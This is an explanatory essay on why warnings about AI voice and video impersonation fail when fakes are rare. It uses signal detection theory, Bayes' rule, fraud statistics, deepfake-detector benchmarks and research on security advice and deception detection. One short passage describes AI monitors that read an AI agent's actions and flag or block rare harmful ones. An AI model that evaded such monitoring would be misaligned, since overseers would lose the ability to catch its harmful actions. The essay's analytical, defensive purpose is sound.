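# Why warnings about AI impersonation fail when fakes are rare, and which checks still work

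## What is a warning about AI impersonation, and how rare are the fakes?

AI impersonation is the use of software to copy a particular person's voice, face or writing style closely enough that people mistake the copy for the real person. Fraudsters use it to get money or break into company computer networks. The tools are easy to find. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the security firm McAfee needed only three seconds of speech to make a clone with an 85% match to the original speaker. Consumer Reports examined six popular cloning products in 2025, and four of them would copy a voice from public recordings once the user ticked a box asserting the legal right to do so. Governments, banks and employers commonly respond by telling people to watch for fakes. How much these warnings can achieve depends heavily on how rare fakes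 are among the calls and messages people receive.

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of the parent company Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. The fraudsters then phoned him using an AI copy of the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm, which made the request seem independently confirmed. Molesini told the finance department to arrange the transfers, and €95 million went to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad, and about €53 million came back. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) bases this account on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.

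### Advisories, alerts and flags

Molesini could have received two kinds of warning. Someone could have told him months earlier that criminals clone voices, or something could have marked that call as suspect while he was on it.

The early sort is a *general advisory*, which goes to a whole population and isn't about any particular call. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists 37 public service announcements for that year, at least ten of which have titles about impersonation or faked media. An announcement in May described a messaging campaign in which criminals posed as senior US officials. The FBI issued another in December because the campaign was continuing. Some advisories also recommend a procedure, such as the family code word that the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun proposes in Arshad's article.

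An *alert* concerns one call, message or payment. A phone raises an alert when it labels an incoming number as probable spam, and a banking app raises one when it interrupts a transfer to ask whether the customer knows the payee. People can raise alerts too. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff telephone the police when they think a criminal may have targeted a customer. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) records 12,034 such emergency calls in 2025.

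A *flag*, as used here, marks a suspect action by an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads what the agent does and flags or blocks suspect actions. It has to pick out the rare harmful action from a great many harmless ones, and the harmful action need not involve impersonation.

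An advisory leaves all the detection to the recipient, on every call, for as long as the danger lasts. With an alert or a flag, a machine or another person has already judged one item, and the recipient has to decide whether to believe that judgement.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe the structure all of these tasks share. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s, partly for radar operators who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. An observer faces a stream of items, a few of which are fake, and either flags each one or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes.

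| | The item is fake | The item is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Observer flags it | Hit | False alarm |
| Observer lets it pass | Miss | Correct rejection |

Suppose a bank clerk listens to 200 recorded calls, 100 from real customers and 100 from clones of their voices. The clerk flags 80 of the cloned calls and 10 of the real ones. The *hit rate*, the share of fakes that the observer flags, is 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. The *false alarm rate*, the share of genuine items that the observer flags, is 10%.

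Those percentages depend on two things, sensitivity and the criterion. In the theory, every call gives the clerk some impression of oddness. Genuine calls form a bell curve along the scale of oddness, and clones form a second, overlapping curve of the same width further up the scale. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the point on the scale above which the clerk judges a call to be fake, so a higher criterion means the clerk demands more evidence.

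Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

In this formula, z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For the clerk, the formula gives 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. The criterion is 1.28 standard deviations above the average genuine call.

If a bulletin about cloned voices alarms the clerk into flagging anything more than half a standard deviation above the average genuine call, hits rise from 80 to about 95, but false alarms triple from 10 to about 31. The clerk has become more willing to say "fake" but no better at telling fakes from genuine calls. If instead the cloning software improves enough to bring the peaks within one standard deviation of each other, and the clerk goes back to the old criterion, hits fall to about 39 while false alarms stay at 10.

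"Be alert" is therefore advice about the criterion. To raise sensitivity, an advisory has to give people a cue that distinguishes copies from originals. The FBI describes a few for video job interviews, such as lip movements that don't match the voice, or a cough with no matching movement on screen. It also warns that synthetic content is becoming harder to detect, so these cues may not stay useful for long.

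### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is the figure most people would ask for first. In the clerk's test it was 85%, from 80 hits and 90 correct rejections among 200 calls. But half the calls in that test were clones, far more than on a working day. Suppose instead that 1 call in 10,000 is fake. A colleague who judges every call genuine would be 99.99% accurate, with a hit rate of zero. The clerk would catch four fakes in five but would be only about 90% accurate, because the clerk would also flag a tenth of the genuine calls.

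The hit rate and the false alarm rate don't depend on the mix of fake and genuine items, because each describes a single column of the table. A company that advertises a "99% accurate" deepfake detector tells its customers very little unless it also gives both rates, or at least the mix in its test. Precision, the share of flagged items that are fake, does depend on the mix, and it worsens the most when fakes are rare.

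### What the official figures can and cannot show

The *base rate* is the share of all interactions that are fake. Official statistics measure it only indirectly, and the best-known figures are counts of complaints.

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them, about 2.2%, as related to AI, with losses of about $893 million. It applied the label only if the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The count therefore misses victims who never realise that the voice on the phone was a clone, and includes those who blame a chatbot for a persuasive investment pitch, even though the chatbot may not have impersonated anyone. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble,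 at just over $5 million. Its breakdown of the AI complaints by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 of the 22,364.

The 2.2% is a share of complaints, which people file when they think they have encountered a crime. It leaves out the year's ordinary calls and messages, nearly all of them genuine, so even a perfect count would not give a base rate.

Many victims do not appear in it either. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults, and 6% said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025. Only 13% of the scams in the survey had reached the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. Respondents thought 12% of the scams had involved AI or a deepfake, more than five times the share among the FBI's complaints. Part of that gap is probably because Gallup asked about AI directly, while the FBI counted mentions of it.

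Gallup's figures suggest that about 0.7% of adults (12% of 6%) lost money in 2025 to a scam that seemed to involve AI. If we guess that a person receives 20 calls and messages a day, or about 7,300 a year, then around one in a million interactions would be a successful AI scam. Including failed attempts would raise the rate by an unknown amount.

Payment data are better because banks count genuine payments too. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank jointly analyse all payments and the fraudulent subset across the European Economic Area, by value and by number. According to the trade publication Payment Expert (2025), they found that fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments from 2022 to 2024, or €1 in every €50,000. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), the Cypriot part of the same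 data shows that around 0.01% of the country's card payments by number were fraudulent in 2024, or 1 in 10,000.

These rates cover fraud of every kind, so they overstate how often someone pays an impostor. Most payment fraud involves no conversation with a fake boss or daughter. For Britain in 2025, Neopay reports 3.81 million unauthorised cases, in which the account holder never approved the payment, and 248,070 cases of "authorised push payment" fraud, in which a criminal deceives the victim into sending the money. The second group is about 6% of the total, and it includes people who paid for goods that never existed.

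It also understates how often impostors try. UK Finance counts a case only when somebody loses money, and it reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, so the value of attempted fraud was more than three times the value of successful fraud. Separately, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports about 438,300 claims from deceived payers in the 18 months to March 2026, but does not compare them with the number of payments, so the count does not give a rate.

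### Rare among which calls?

Fraud rates vary widely around these averages. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require the strong authentication that European banks must apply. In Britain, Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports much lower fraud rates for businesses than for consumers, and lower rates for recurring payments than for single immediate ones.

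Scam attempts in general are common. Gallup found that 41% of American adults encountered at least one a day in 2025. But Gallup asked about attempts in which respondents lost nothing, meaning the texts, calls and listings that people already suspected. Fakes are rare among the contacts a person has good reason to trust, such as a message from their chief executive or a call in their daughter's voice.

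What a caller asks for changes the odds that the call is fake. In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Arshad recounts that Del Mastro followed the caller's instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, while her daughter was at work. Although calls in a daughter's voice nearly always come from the daughter, calls from an unknown number that demand a ransom for her are probably fraudulent more often than not, so fakes are not rare among them. The relevant base rate is the one for the narrowest class of call the listener can recognise at the time, which under pressure may not be very narrow.

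It is hard to tell whether the fakes are becoming more common. The FBI first counted mentions of AI in 2025, so it has no trend to report. Complaints of government impersonation from people aged 60 and over nearly doubled in a year, from 4,521 to 8,628, but they cover every method, not just AI. In Britain, confirmed fraud cases rose 11% in 2025, to 4.06 million. Yet losses to impersonation scams and to "CEO fraud", in which the criminal poses as the victim's boss, fell to their lowest level since the series began in 2020. UK Finance, a trade body, credits investment in fraud prevention together with customer education and awareness, both of which its members pay for. The fall is some evidence against the view that awareness campaigns are useless, but the totals cannot separate the effect of education from that of the banks' own controls.

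Any calculation that puts fakes at 1 in 10,000, including those that follow, therefore starts from an assumption. The number makes the arithmetic easy, and it matches the Cypriot card fraud figure only by coincidence, since that figure measures something else. The true rate could be a hundred times lower for cloned voices that succeed against ordinary people. It could be far higher, and may be rising, for urgent requests that a finance department pay a new account abroad.

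## Why are most alarms false when fakes are rare?

If 1 in 10,000 calls and messages is fake, a million of them include 100 fakes and 999,900 genuine ones. Suppose a detector, human or machine, has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the fakes and 9,999 of the genuine ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, so precision is about 0.9%, or one true alarm in 112.

This is a good detector by most standards. The bank clerk would raise 80 true alarms and 99,990 false ones on the same million calls. Both raise mostly false alarms because genuine calls outnumber fakes by 9,999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of genuine calls produces far more false alarms than there are fakes.

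### Bayes' rule

The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all interactions that are fake and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are genuine and flagged.

Odds make the same rule easier to use:

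odds of a fake after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (h / f)

For this detector, h / f is 90, so an alarm is strong evidence and multiplies the odds of a fake by 90. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so they rise to only about 1 to 111.

Any large gain in precision has to come from a lower false alarm rate. A perfect hit rate would raise h / f only from 90 to 100, and precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% while keeping the hit rate at 90% would raise precision to 8.3%. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate must fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in roughly 11,000 genuine items.

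The table gives precision for a hit rate of 90%.

| Share of interactions that are fake | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% | False alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

If the base rate of fakes falls tenfold, the false alarm rate must also fall about tenfold to keep the same precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through several of these cases for a defence that interrupts suspicious calls. It recommends that vendors quote precision over a range of plausible base rates, because nobody knows the true one.

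A stricter criterion alone cannot lower the false alarm rate that far without causing the detector to miss most of the fakes. The detector's d′ is about 3.6, so if its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a criterion strict enough to make half its alarms true would catch only about 36 of the 100 fakes.

### The argument's origin in computer security

Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to intrusion detection systems, programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. In the full version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Most people guess far higher because they ignore the disease's low base rate, an error called the base-rate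 fallacy.

Axelsson then supposed a small office network that writes a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore about 2 in 100,000 records. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a system that caught every intrusion would reach a precision of 66%, and one that caught only 70% of them would still reach 58%, so the hit rate makes little difference to precision. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even if the system catches every intrusion, and Axelsson expected that people would then stop caring when the alarm went off.

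The weakest part of the argument was its estimate of how many false alarms people will tolerate. Nobody had run experiments on security staff, so Axelsson relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Burglars had long known that false alarms make guards less wary. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice to tamper with an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off by mistake.

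Axelsson also compared the requirement with published test results. Several systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be true. Some programs that looked for signatures of known attacks came close to meeting the requirement, but Axelsson doubted that the laboratory traffic was varied enough for the results to be conclusive.

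### Why test scores flatter deepfake detectors

*SoK*, a University of Florida survey by Layton, Tucker and colleagues (2024), applied the argument to deepfakes. It compared 45 datasets of video, images and speech used to train and test deepfake detectors with 15 datasets from intrusion detection. Fakes are usually the majority in the deepfake data, whereas attacks are usually the minority in the intrusion data. Across the speech datasets, the base rate of fakes was 88%, and in the test portion of ASVspoof 2021, a standard benchmark for fake speech, about 97% of the recordings were fake.

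Testing a detector on a set that is half fake hides how often its alarms would be false when fakes are rare. If a detector has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, 98.9% of its alarms are correct on the half-fake set, but only 0.9% are correct when 1 item in 10,000 is fake. Training data with too many fakes can also make a detector raise more false alarms. When Layton and colleagues trained one speech detector on data that was 90% fake, it flagged 54.4% of a large collection of genuine recordings. When they trained it on data that was 25% fake, it flagged 0.09%. Even on the generous assumption that this second version caught every fake, only 10% of its alarms would be correct if 1 recording in 10,000 were fake. In their tests, adding genuine speech to the training data also made detectors worse at catching fakes.

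The usual measure for speech detectors, the *equal error rate*, can understate how many false alarms they raise in use. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine items it flags. About 90% of the speech datasets used it, and about half used nothing else. Testers can find that threshold only afterwards, from labelled results, but a bank must set one in advance. The best detector that Layton and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 4.14%, yet at its default threshold it flagged 26.9% of genuine speech. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) describes a detector with an equal error rate of 11.2% on speech collected outside the laboratory. With a threshold carried over from an older benchmark, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech.

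Layton and colleagues imagined a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month. They took a base rate of 1 fake in 1,074 calls, or about four a month, from industry figures on call-centre fraud. The best detector catches all four fakes but also flags 1,182 real callers. Its precision is 0.34%, which means about one alarm in 300 is correct. A much cruder detector, with an equal error rate of 25.5%, catches only two of the four but flags only about 387 real callers (the paper prints 38, which doesn't fit its own rates). Its precision is slightly higher, at 0.47%, though a manager choosing by equal error rate would never have considered it.

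They also tried a stricter threshold. It cut one detector's false alarm rate from 36.2% to 1%, but also lowered its hit rate from 95.9% to 53%. At a base rate of about 1 in 1,000, precision rose from 0.26% to 4.9%.

### Recent detectors on recent fakes

Those experiments used detectors and fakes that are now several years old. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes from social media, but those detectors and fakes are also several years old. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely, and the best ones are for audio.

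Podonos, a company that runs an independent leaderboard, tests audio detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half genuine and half from about 25 current speech generators, and keeps the answers private. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for Neural Defend, reproduce the October 2026 results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Neural Defend's two models share first place with three errors each, for a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. The leading system's overall error rate was 1.95% in May, so progress has been fast. But nine of the 18 commercial entries flagged at least 2.4% of the genuine clips, and Reality Defender's entry flagged 53.7% of the genuine clips it accepted for analysis.

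The winners raised two or three false alarms on 2,262 genuine clips. At that rate, if 1 in 10,000 clips were fake, only 7% to 10% of alarms would be correct. With a false alarm rate of 2.4%, less than 0.5% would be correct, even if the detector caught every fake. The test is also too small to show that any product meets the 0.009% requirement. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run about 33,000 genuine clips without a single false alarm.

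The clips are also clean studio recordings. Podonos has made versions that imitate landline and mobile calls, but had published no results for them as of the October release. *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026) reports that two detectors flagged only 1.7% and 0.4% of the seconds in genuine recordings of real meetings, but their detection rates were 9% and 21%. At 1.7%, about ten seconds of a ten-minute call would be flagged. If any flagged second sets off an alarm, the false alarm rate per call could be far higher than the rate per second.

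Ordinary processing can make genuine speech look fake too. Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to their output so that software can recognise it later. In *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), a commercial detector wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine English clips, and 13% after the researchers added one such watermark. The detector had apparently learned to treat the watermark as a sign of fakery.

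Video detectors do much worse. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine academic detectors on silent five-second clips of people speaking, made with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The equal error rates ranged from 36% to 56%; guessing would give 50%. At the best detector's equal-error threshold, an alarm would raise the chance of a fake from 1 in 10,000 to less than 2 in 10,000. Outdated training explains part of this. After they retrained the best detector on clips from one of the newer generators, it separated real from fake well for three of the four commercial generators. Retraining it on clips from a different new generator made it slightly worse on average. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) also identifies unfamiliar generation methods as the hardest problem for speech detectors.

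Commercial tools have also performed poorly on video. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. About four in five of the videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have been right about 80% of the time. All three commercial video tools were less accurate than that. The study doesn't list false alarm rates, but its other percentages imply that one tool, AI or Not, wrongly flagged 1 of 32 genuine images and 19 of 32 genuine videos. These are rough estimates because there were so few genuine items.

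*LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve detectors on a much larger sample of genuine still images, 9,115 smartphone photos. Several detectors flagged 11% or fewer of the photos when the threshold came from older synthetic images. With thresholds fitted to current AI images, false alarm rates ranged from 17% to 91%. Most of the photos came from phones several years old, so the results are weak evidence about newer phones, which process pictures more heavily.

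None of these tests measures the false alarm rate on ordinary phone calls, which is what a bank or a parent would most want to know. Researchers have mostly worked on other problems. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection and found that 71% dealt with faked video of public figures, while less than 1% dealt with voice-clone scam calls or fake intimate images of private people.

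### When false alarms are cheap

A detector with low precision can still be useful if its alarms are easy to check. A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast a hundred times and for a fire once is still worth having, because checking the kitchen takes a few seconds. Layton and colleagues give a similar example in which software labels suspect images on websites already known for fake news, and readers decide whether to check further. A wrong label does little harm there, so they prefer the looser of two thresholds, which catches 90% of the fakes instead of 83%. But they also assume that half the images are fake, so nearly all the alarms are true anyway.

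When fakes are this rare, alarms are worth checking only if catching one fake justifies handling about 111 false alarms. Suppose every alarm in the million interactions leads to a three-minute call to a number already on file. The 10,089 calls take about 500 hours and stop at most 90 frauds, so each fraud stopped takes at least five and a half hours of work. That much work is justified for transfers on the scale of Fideuram's €95 million, but not for everyday calls in which most impostors would have got nothing. Ho and colleagues also accept more false alarms when an alarm prompts a call-back before a high-value transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

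The call-back must also be able to establish whether the request is genuine. Molesini's apparent second confirmation at Fideuram came from the fraudsters. A second person who only listens to the same voice may repeat the first mistake. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) recommends using speech detectors to trigger secondary checks and advises against letting them alone decide whether a payment goes through.

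False alarms can do more harm than taking up three minutes of staff time per call. After a hundred call-backs to genuine customers, an employee may start to skip them, and the next fraud gets through despite the alarm. False alarms that block a payment or lock an account also take up the customer's time, which the bank may not count. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a 2008 study of the same dilemma in computer security, notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. It proposes policies that wait before responding.

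An organisation can also limit checks to high-value decisions, which Ho and colleagues note raises the base rate of fakes among the items checked. If 1 in 100 urgent requests to pay a new account were fake, the detector that gave 111 false alarms for every true one would give about 1.1.

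## When is it reasonable to ignore a warning?

A bank that makes 111 needless call-backs for every fraud it stops can still come out ahead if the fraud would have cost enough. Anyone who receives a warning faces the same trade-off, and signal detection theory has a standard rule for it. Treat an item as fake when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the item were fake than if it were genuine, and p is the base rate (b in the formula for precision). A check is worth making when the odds that this particular item is fake exceed the cost of a needless check divided by the cost of a miss. The rule comes from using the odds form of Bayes' rule to calculate those odds. *The Effect of Decentralized Behavioral Decision Making on System-Level Risk* (Kaivanto, 2014) applies the rule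 to phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. In that paper, each cost is how much more the error costs than the right decision would.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a needless check costs $5 of somebody's time and a successful fraud costs $5,000, roughly what Del Mastro lost. A miss then costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. Suppose also that the observer's d′ is 1.29, a value from an experiment described in the next section.

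If 1 item in 10,000 is fake, the threshold is 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio reaches 10 at

(ln 10) / 1.29 + 1.29 / 2 ≈ 2.43

standard deviations above the average genuine item. Only about 13% of fakes and 0.75% of genuine items lie beyond that point. An ideal observer, who knows both curves and applies the rule perfectly, therefore lets 87% of the fakes through. Catching more of them would cost more in needless checks than it saved.

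Now assume that 1 item in 100 is fake, as might be true of unexpected requests for money. The threshold falls to 99 / 1,000, or about 0.1, which lies 1.15 standard deviations below the average genuine item. The ideal observer flags about 99% of the fakes and 87% of the genuine requests, which is nearly the same as checking every request.

The table compares the total harm under three policies per 10,000 items, measured in needless checks. The totals apply if a check always exposes a fake.

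| Share of items that are fake | Believe everything | Check what the ideal observer flags | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 950 | 9,999 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | about 9,400 | 9,900 |

In each row, using the evidence perfectly saves only about 5% compared with the better of the two policies that ignore it. People judge less well than the ideal observer, so they would save less or nothing.

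### Why the type of request should trigger the check

Someone who knew only the type of request, and not how the call sounded, would do almost as well as the ideal observer in both cases, because the type of request is much stronger evidence than the voice. With a d′ of 1.29, hearing a call that sounds as odd as the average fake multiplies the odds that it is fake by about 2.3. Learning that the call is an unexpected request for money multiplies them by about 100, if the two assumed base rates are right.

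The type of request is also evidence that a fraudster can't easily remove. Better software makes a clone sound more like the original, but the fraudster still has to ask for the money. If d′ fell to 0.5, the ideal observer would flag practically nothing in the first case and practically everything in the second, so the type of request alone would determine the decision. A fraudster can disguise the request, for instance by presenting a new account number as a routine update. Organisations therefore do better to classify a request by what it would do, such as send money to an account they have never paid before, than by how the caller describes it.

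Judging items individually helps most when about 1 in 1,000 is fake, the rate above which checking everything leads to smaller losses than believing everything. At that rate, the ideal observer catches 74% of fakes, flags 26% of genuine items and halves the losses from either checking or believing everything. But to benefit from this, people would have to know they were near that rate, and they rarely have the figures to tell.

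### Herley's case against security advice

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are making a sound economic choice. Following the advice takes effort from everyone every day, but benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, valued the time of 180 million American internet users at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. If each of them spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses for signs of phishing, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year. Phishers stole about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user. The comparison is similar when only time is counted. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and if each spent ten hours clearing up, the average user would lose 2.2 minutes a year to phishing, against 365 minutes spent following the advice. Banks also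 refunded most stolen money, so many users had even less to gain from checking.

The same method gives a less lopsided answer when applied to the FBI's figures for 2025. Reported losses to all internet crime come to about $77 for each of roughly 270 million American adults. At the wage Herley used, that would justify nearly a minute of precautions a day, if they prevented every loss. The losses that the FBI labelled as AI-related would justify only about two seconds a day, and those from distress scams with cloned voices would justify about five seconds a year. These figures are rough because many victims never report their losses and some of the losses fall on businesses.

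Two seconds a day is too little time to do anything useful about impersonation, but it adds up to about 12 minutes a year, enough for four three-minute checks on unexpected requests for money. Herley's objection therefore defeats advice that asks for constant vigilance, but it is much weaker against a rule that applies a few times a year. Herley also recommended directing advice at the people most at risk and keeping the effort it requires in proportion to the share of people who become victims.

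Some warnings are reasonable to ignore no matter how much harm a missed threat would do. Browsers warn users when a website's certificate, a digital document used to verify its identity, has expired or doesn't match the site. In 2009 Herley could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites almost never used certificates, so they didn't trigger the warning, and nearly every warning users saw was for a legitimate site. The warning's likelihood ratio was therefore close to zero.

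Herley's calculation explains why people might reject advice, but it doesn't show that they make this calculation themselves. Kaivanto points out that most people feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so they may refuse a precaution even when its benefits somewhat outweigh its drawbacks.

### Believing by default

Psychologists who study lying explain the same behaviour differently. According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed, people normally believe a message without considering whether it's honest, until something makes them suspicious. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists a hidden goal, an inconsistency and a warning from a third party among the possible triggers.

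*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives an example close to impersonation. Psychologists often have an assistant pose as another volunteer in an experiment. The real volunteers almost never suspect it, and Levine puts their accuracy at detecting it near zero. People also base their trust on who a message appears to come from. Kaivanto cites an experiment in which people were 4.5 times as likely to click a link in a malicious email when it seemed to come from someone they knew.

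People do a little better when an experimenter asks them to look for lies. Across hundreds of studies they were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, as Levine, in *When to believe lies*, reports. They still believed more often than they doubted, so they judged honest messages more accurately than lies. The Park–Levine model draws out what this means for overall accuracy:

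accuracy = (share of honest messages × accuracy on honest messages) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Suppose a listener correctly judges 61% of honest messages and 47% of lies. In a test that is half lies, overall accuracy is 54%. If only 1 message in 10,000 is a lie, accuracy rises to 61%, although the listener is no better at spotting lies.

In Levine's experiments, people given a general warning beforehand judged lies more accurately and honest messages less accurately, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Suppose a warning raises accuracy on lies from 47% to 57% and lowers accuracy on honest messages from 61% to 51%. By the same formula, overall accuracy stays at 54% when half the messages are lies, but drops from 61% to 51% when only 1 in 10,000 is a lie. A trusting disposition has roughly the opposite effect. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a replication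 in which more trusting people were more inclined to believe what they heard but no better or worse at detecting lies.

Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the model in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, both for people taking part in the conversation and for those only watching (average correlation 0.61). The communication researcher Judee Burgoon disputes the model. According to *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, Burgoon's rival theory holds that people do pick up on whether the other person is being honest, and that taking part in the conversation matters. The formula holds either way because it is only a weighted average. The dispute is over whether the two accuracies stay the same when the setting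 changes.

This research is a limited guide to impersonation because it mostly concerns real people telling lies, whereas a listener facing a clone has to judge whether the speaker is the right person at all. Accuracy also counts every error equally, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that suspicion does more harm than good. Levine argues that trust works better where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, while suspicion helps where deception is "pervasive or pernicious". Those conditions correspond to the base rate and the harm from a miss in the rule for the best criterion. Levine also notes that people discover most lies afterwards, from evidence or a confession, which is soon enough for many everyday lies but usually too late for a wire transfer.

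### Ruinous losses and other people's money

Herley's argument depends on averages. If 1 person in 1,000 loses $50,000, the average loss is $50, but no one loses $50. People pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average, because they couldn't recover from losing the house. The same reasoning can justify checks that fail Herley's test.

In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) add this kind of risk to signal detection theory. Their example is a commuter deciding from the look of the sky whether to cycle or drive. Being caught in heavy rain is much worse than light rain, so they expect a commuter who dislikes risk to drive more often than the average harm from getting wet would justify. Likewise, someone who could lose their life savings should treat a miss as worse than the sum of money alone suggests. If a miss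 is 10,000 times as bad as a needless check, and 1 item in 10,000 is fake, the threshold falls from about 10 to about 1. The ideal observer then catches 74% of the fakes but also flags 26% of the genuine items.

For the largest payments, the amount at risk is enough to justify a check. Fideuram lost about €42 million after the recoveries. If a proper check costs €5, checking every transfer of that size would pay for itself even if only 1 in 8 million were fraudulent.

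Molesini did not stand to lose that €42 million personally, and employees generally bear little of the cost when a fraudster deceives them. Ignoring a warning can therefore be reasonable for an employee even when it is disastrous for the employer. A person who opens a malicious attachment may also expose colleagues and customers. Kaivanto argues that the problem would remain even if the employee's costs matched the organisation's. Using prospect theory, a model of how people actually weigh losses and probabilities, Kaivanto calculates that employees would demand more evidence that an email is malicious than the standard rule does, and so would miss more malicious emails.

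Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, compared the benefits and costs of different ways of reducing phishing risk. Correcting bias in people's threshold for treating an email as phishing had a greater net benefit than improving their ability to tell phishing from legitimate email. This is evidence that more caution can be worthwhile in some settings, despite Herley's figures for the whole population. The study concerns email, though, and doesn't show the same for phone calls, where fakes may be much rarer.

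### When nobody knows the base rate

The two worked cases differ only in the base rate, and a hundredfold difference changed the reasonable response from ignoring nearly everything to checking nearly everything. The base rate for cloned voices is uncertain by at least a factor of 100. Experience doesn't help people estimate it much, because a person may meet no fakes for years, or may never find out about one that succeeded.

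Someone who doesn't know the base rate should use the average of the plausible values, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 seem equally likely. The average is about 1 in 200, and at that rate the ideal observer flags 97% of fakes and 73% of genuine items, if a miss is again as bad as 1,000 needless checks. The higher rate has more influence on the result because most of the expected losses come from it. This is some reason for caution with an unfamiliar kind of request, but not for suspecting a daughter's ordinary calls, since people have long experience of those and the plausible rates are much lower.

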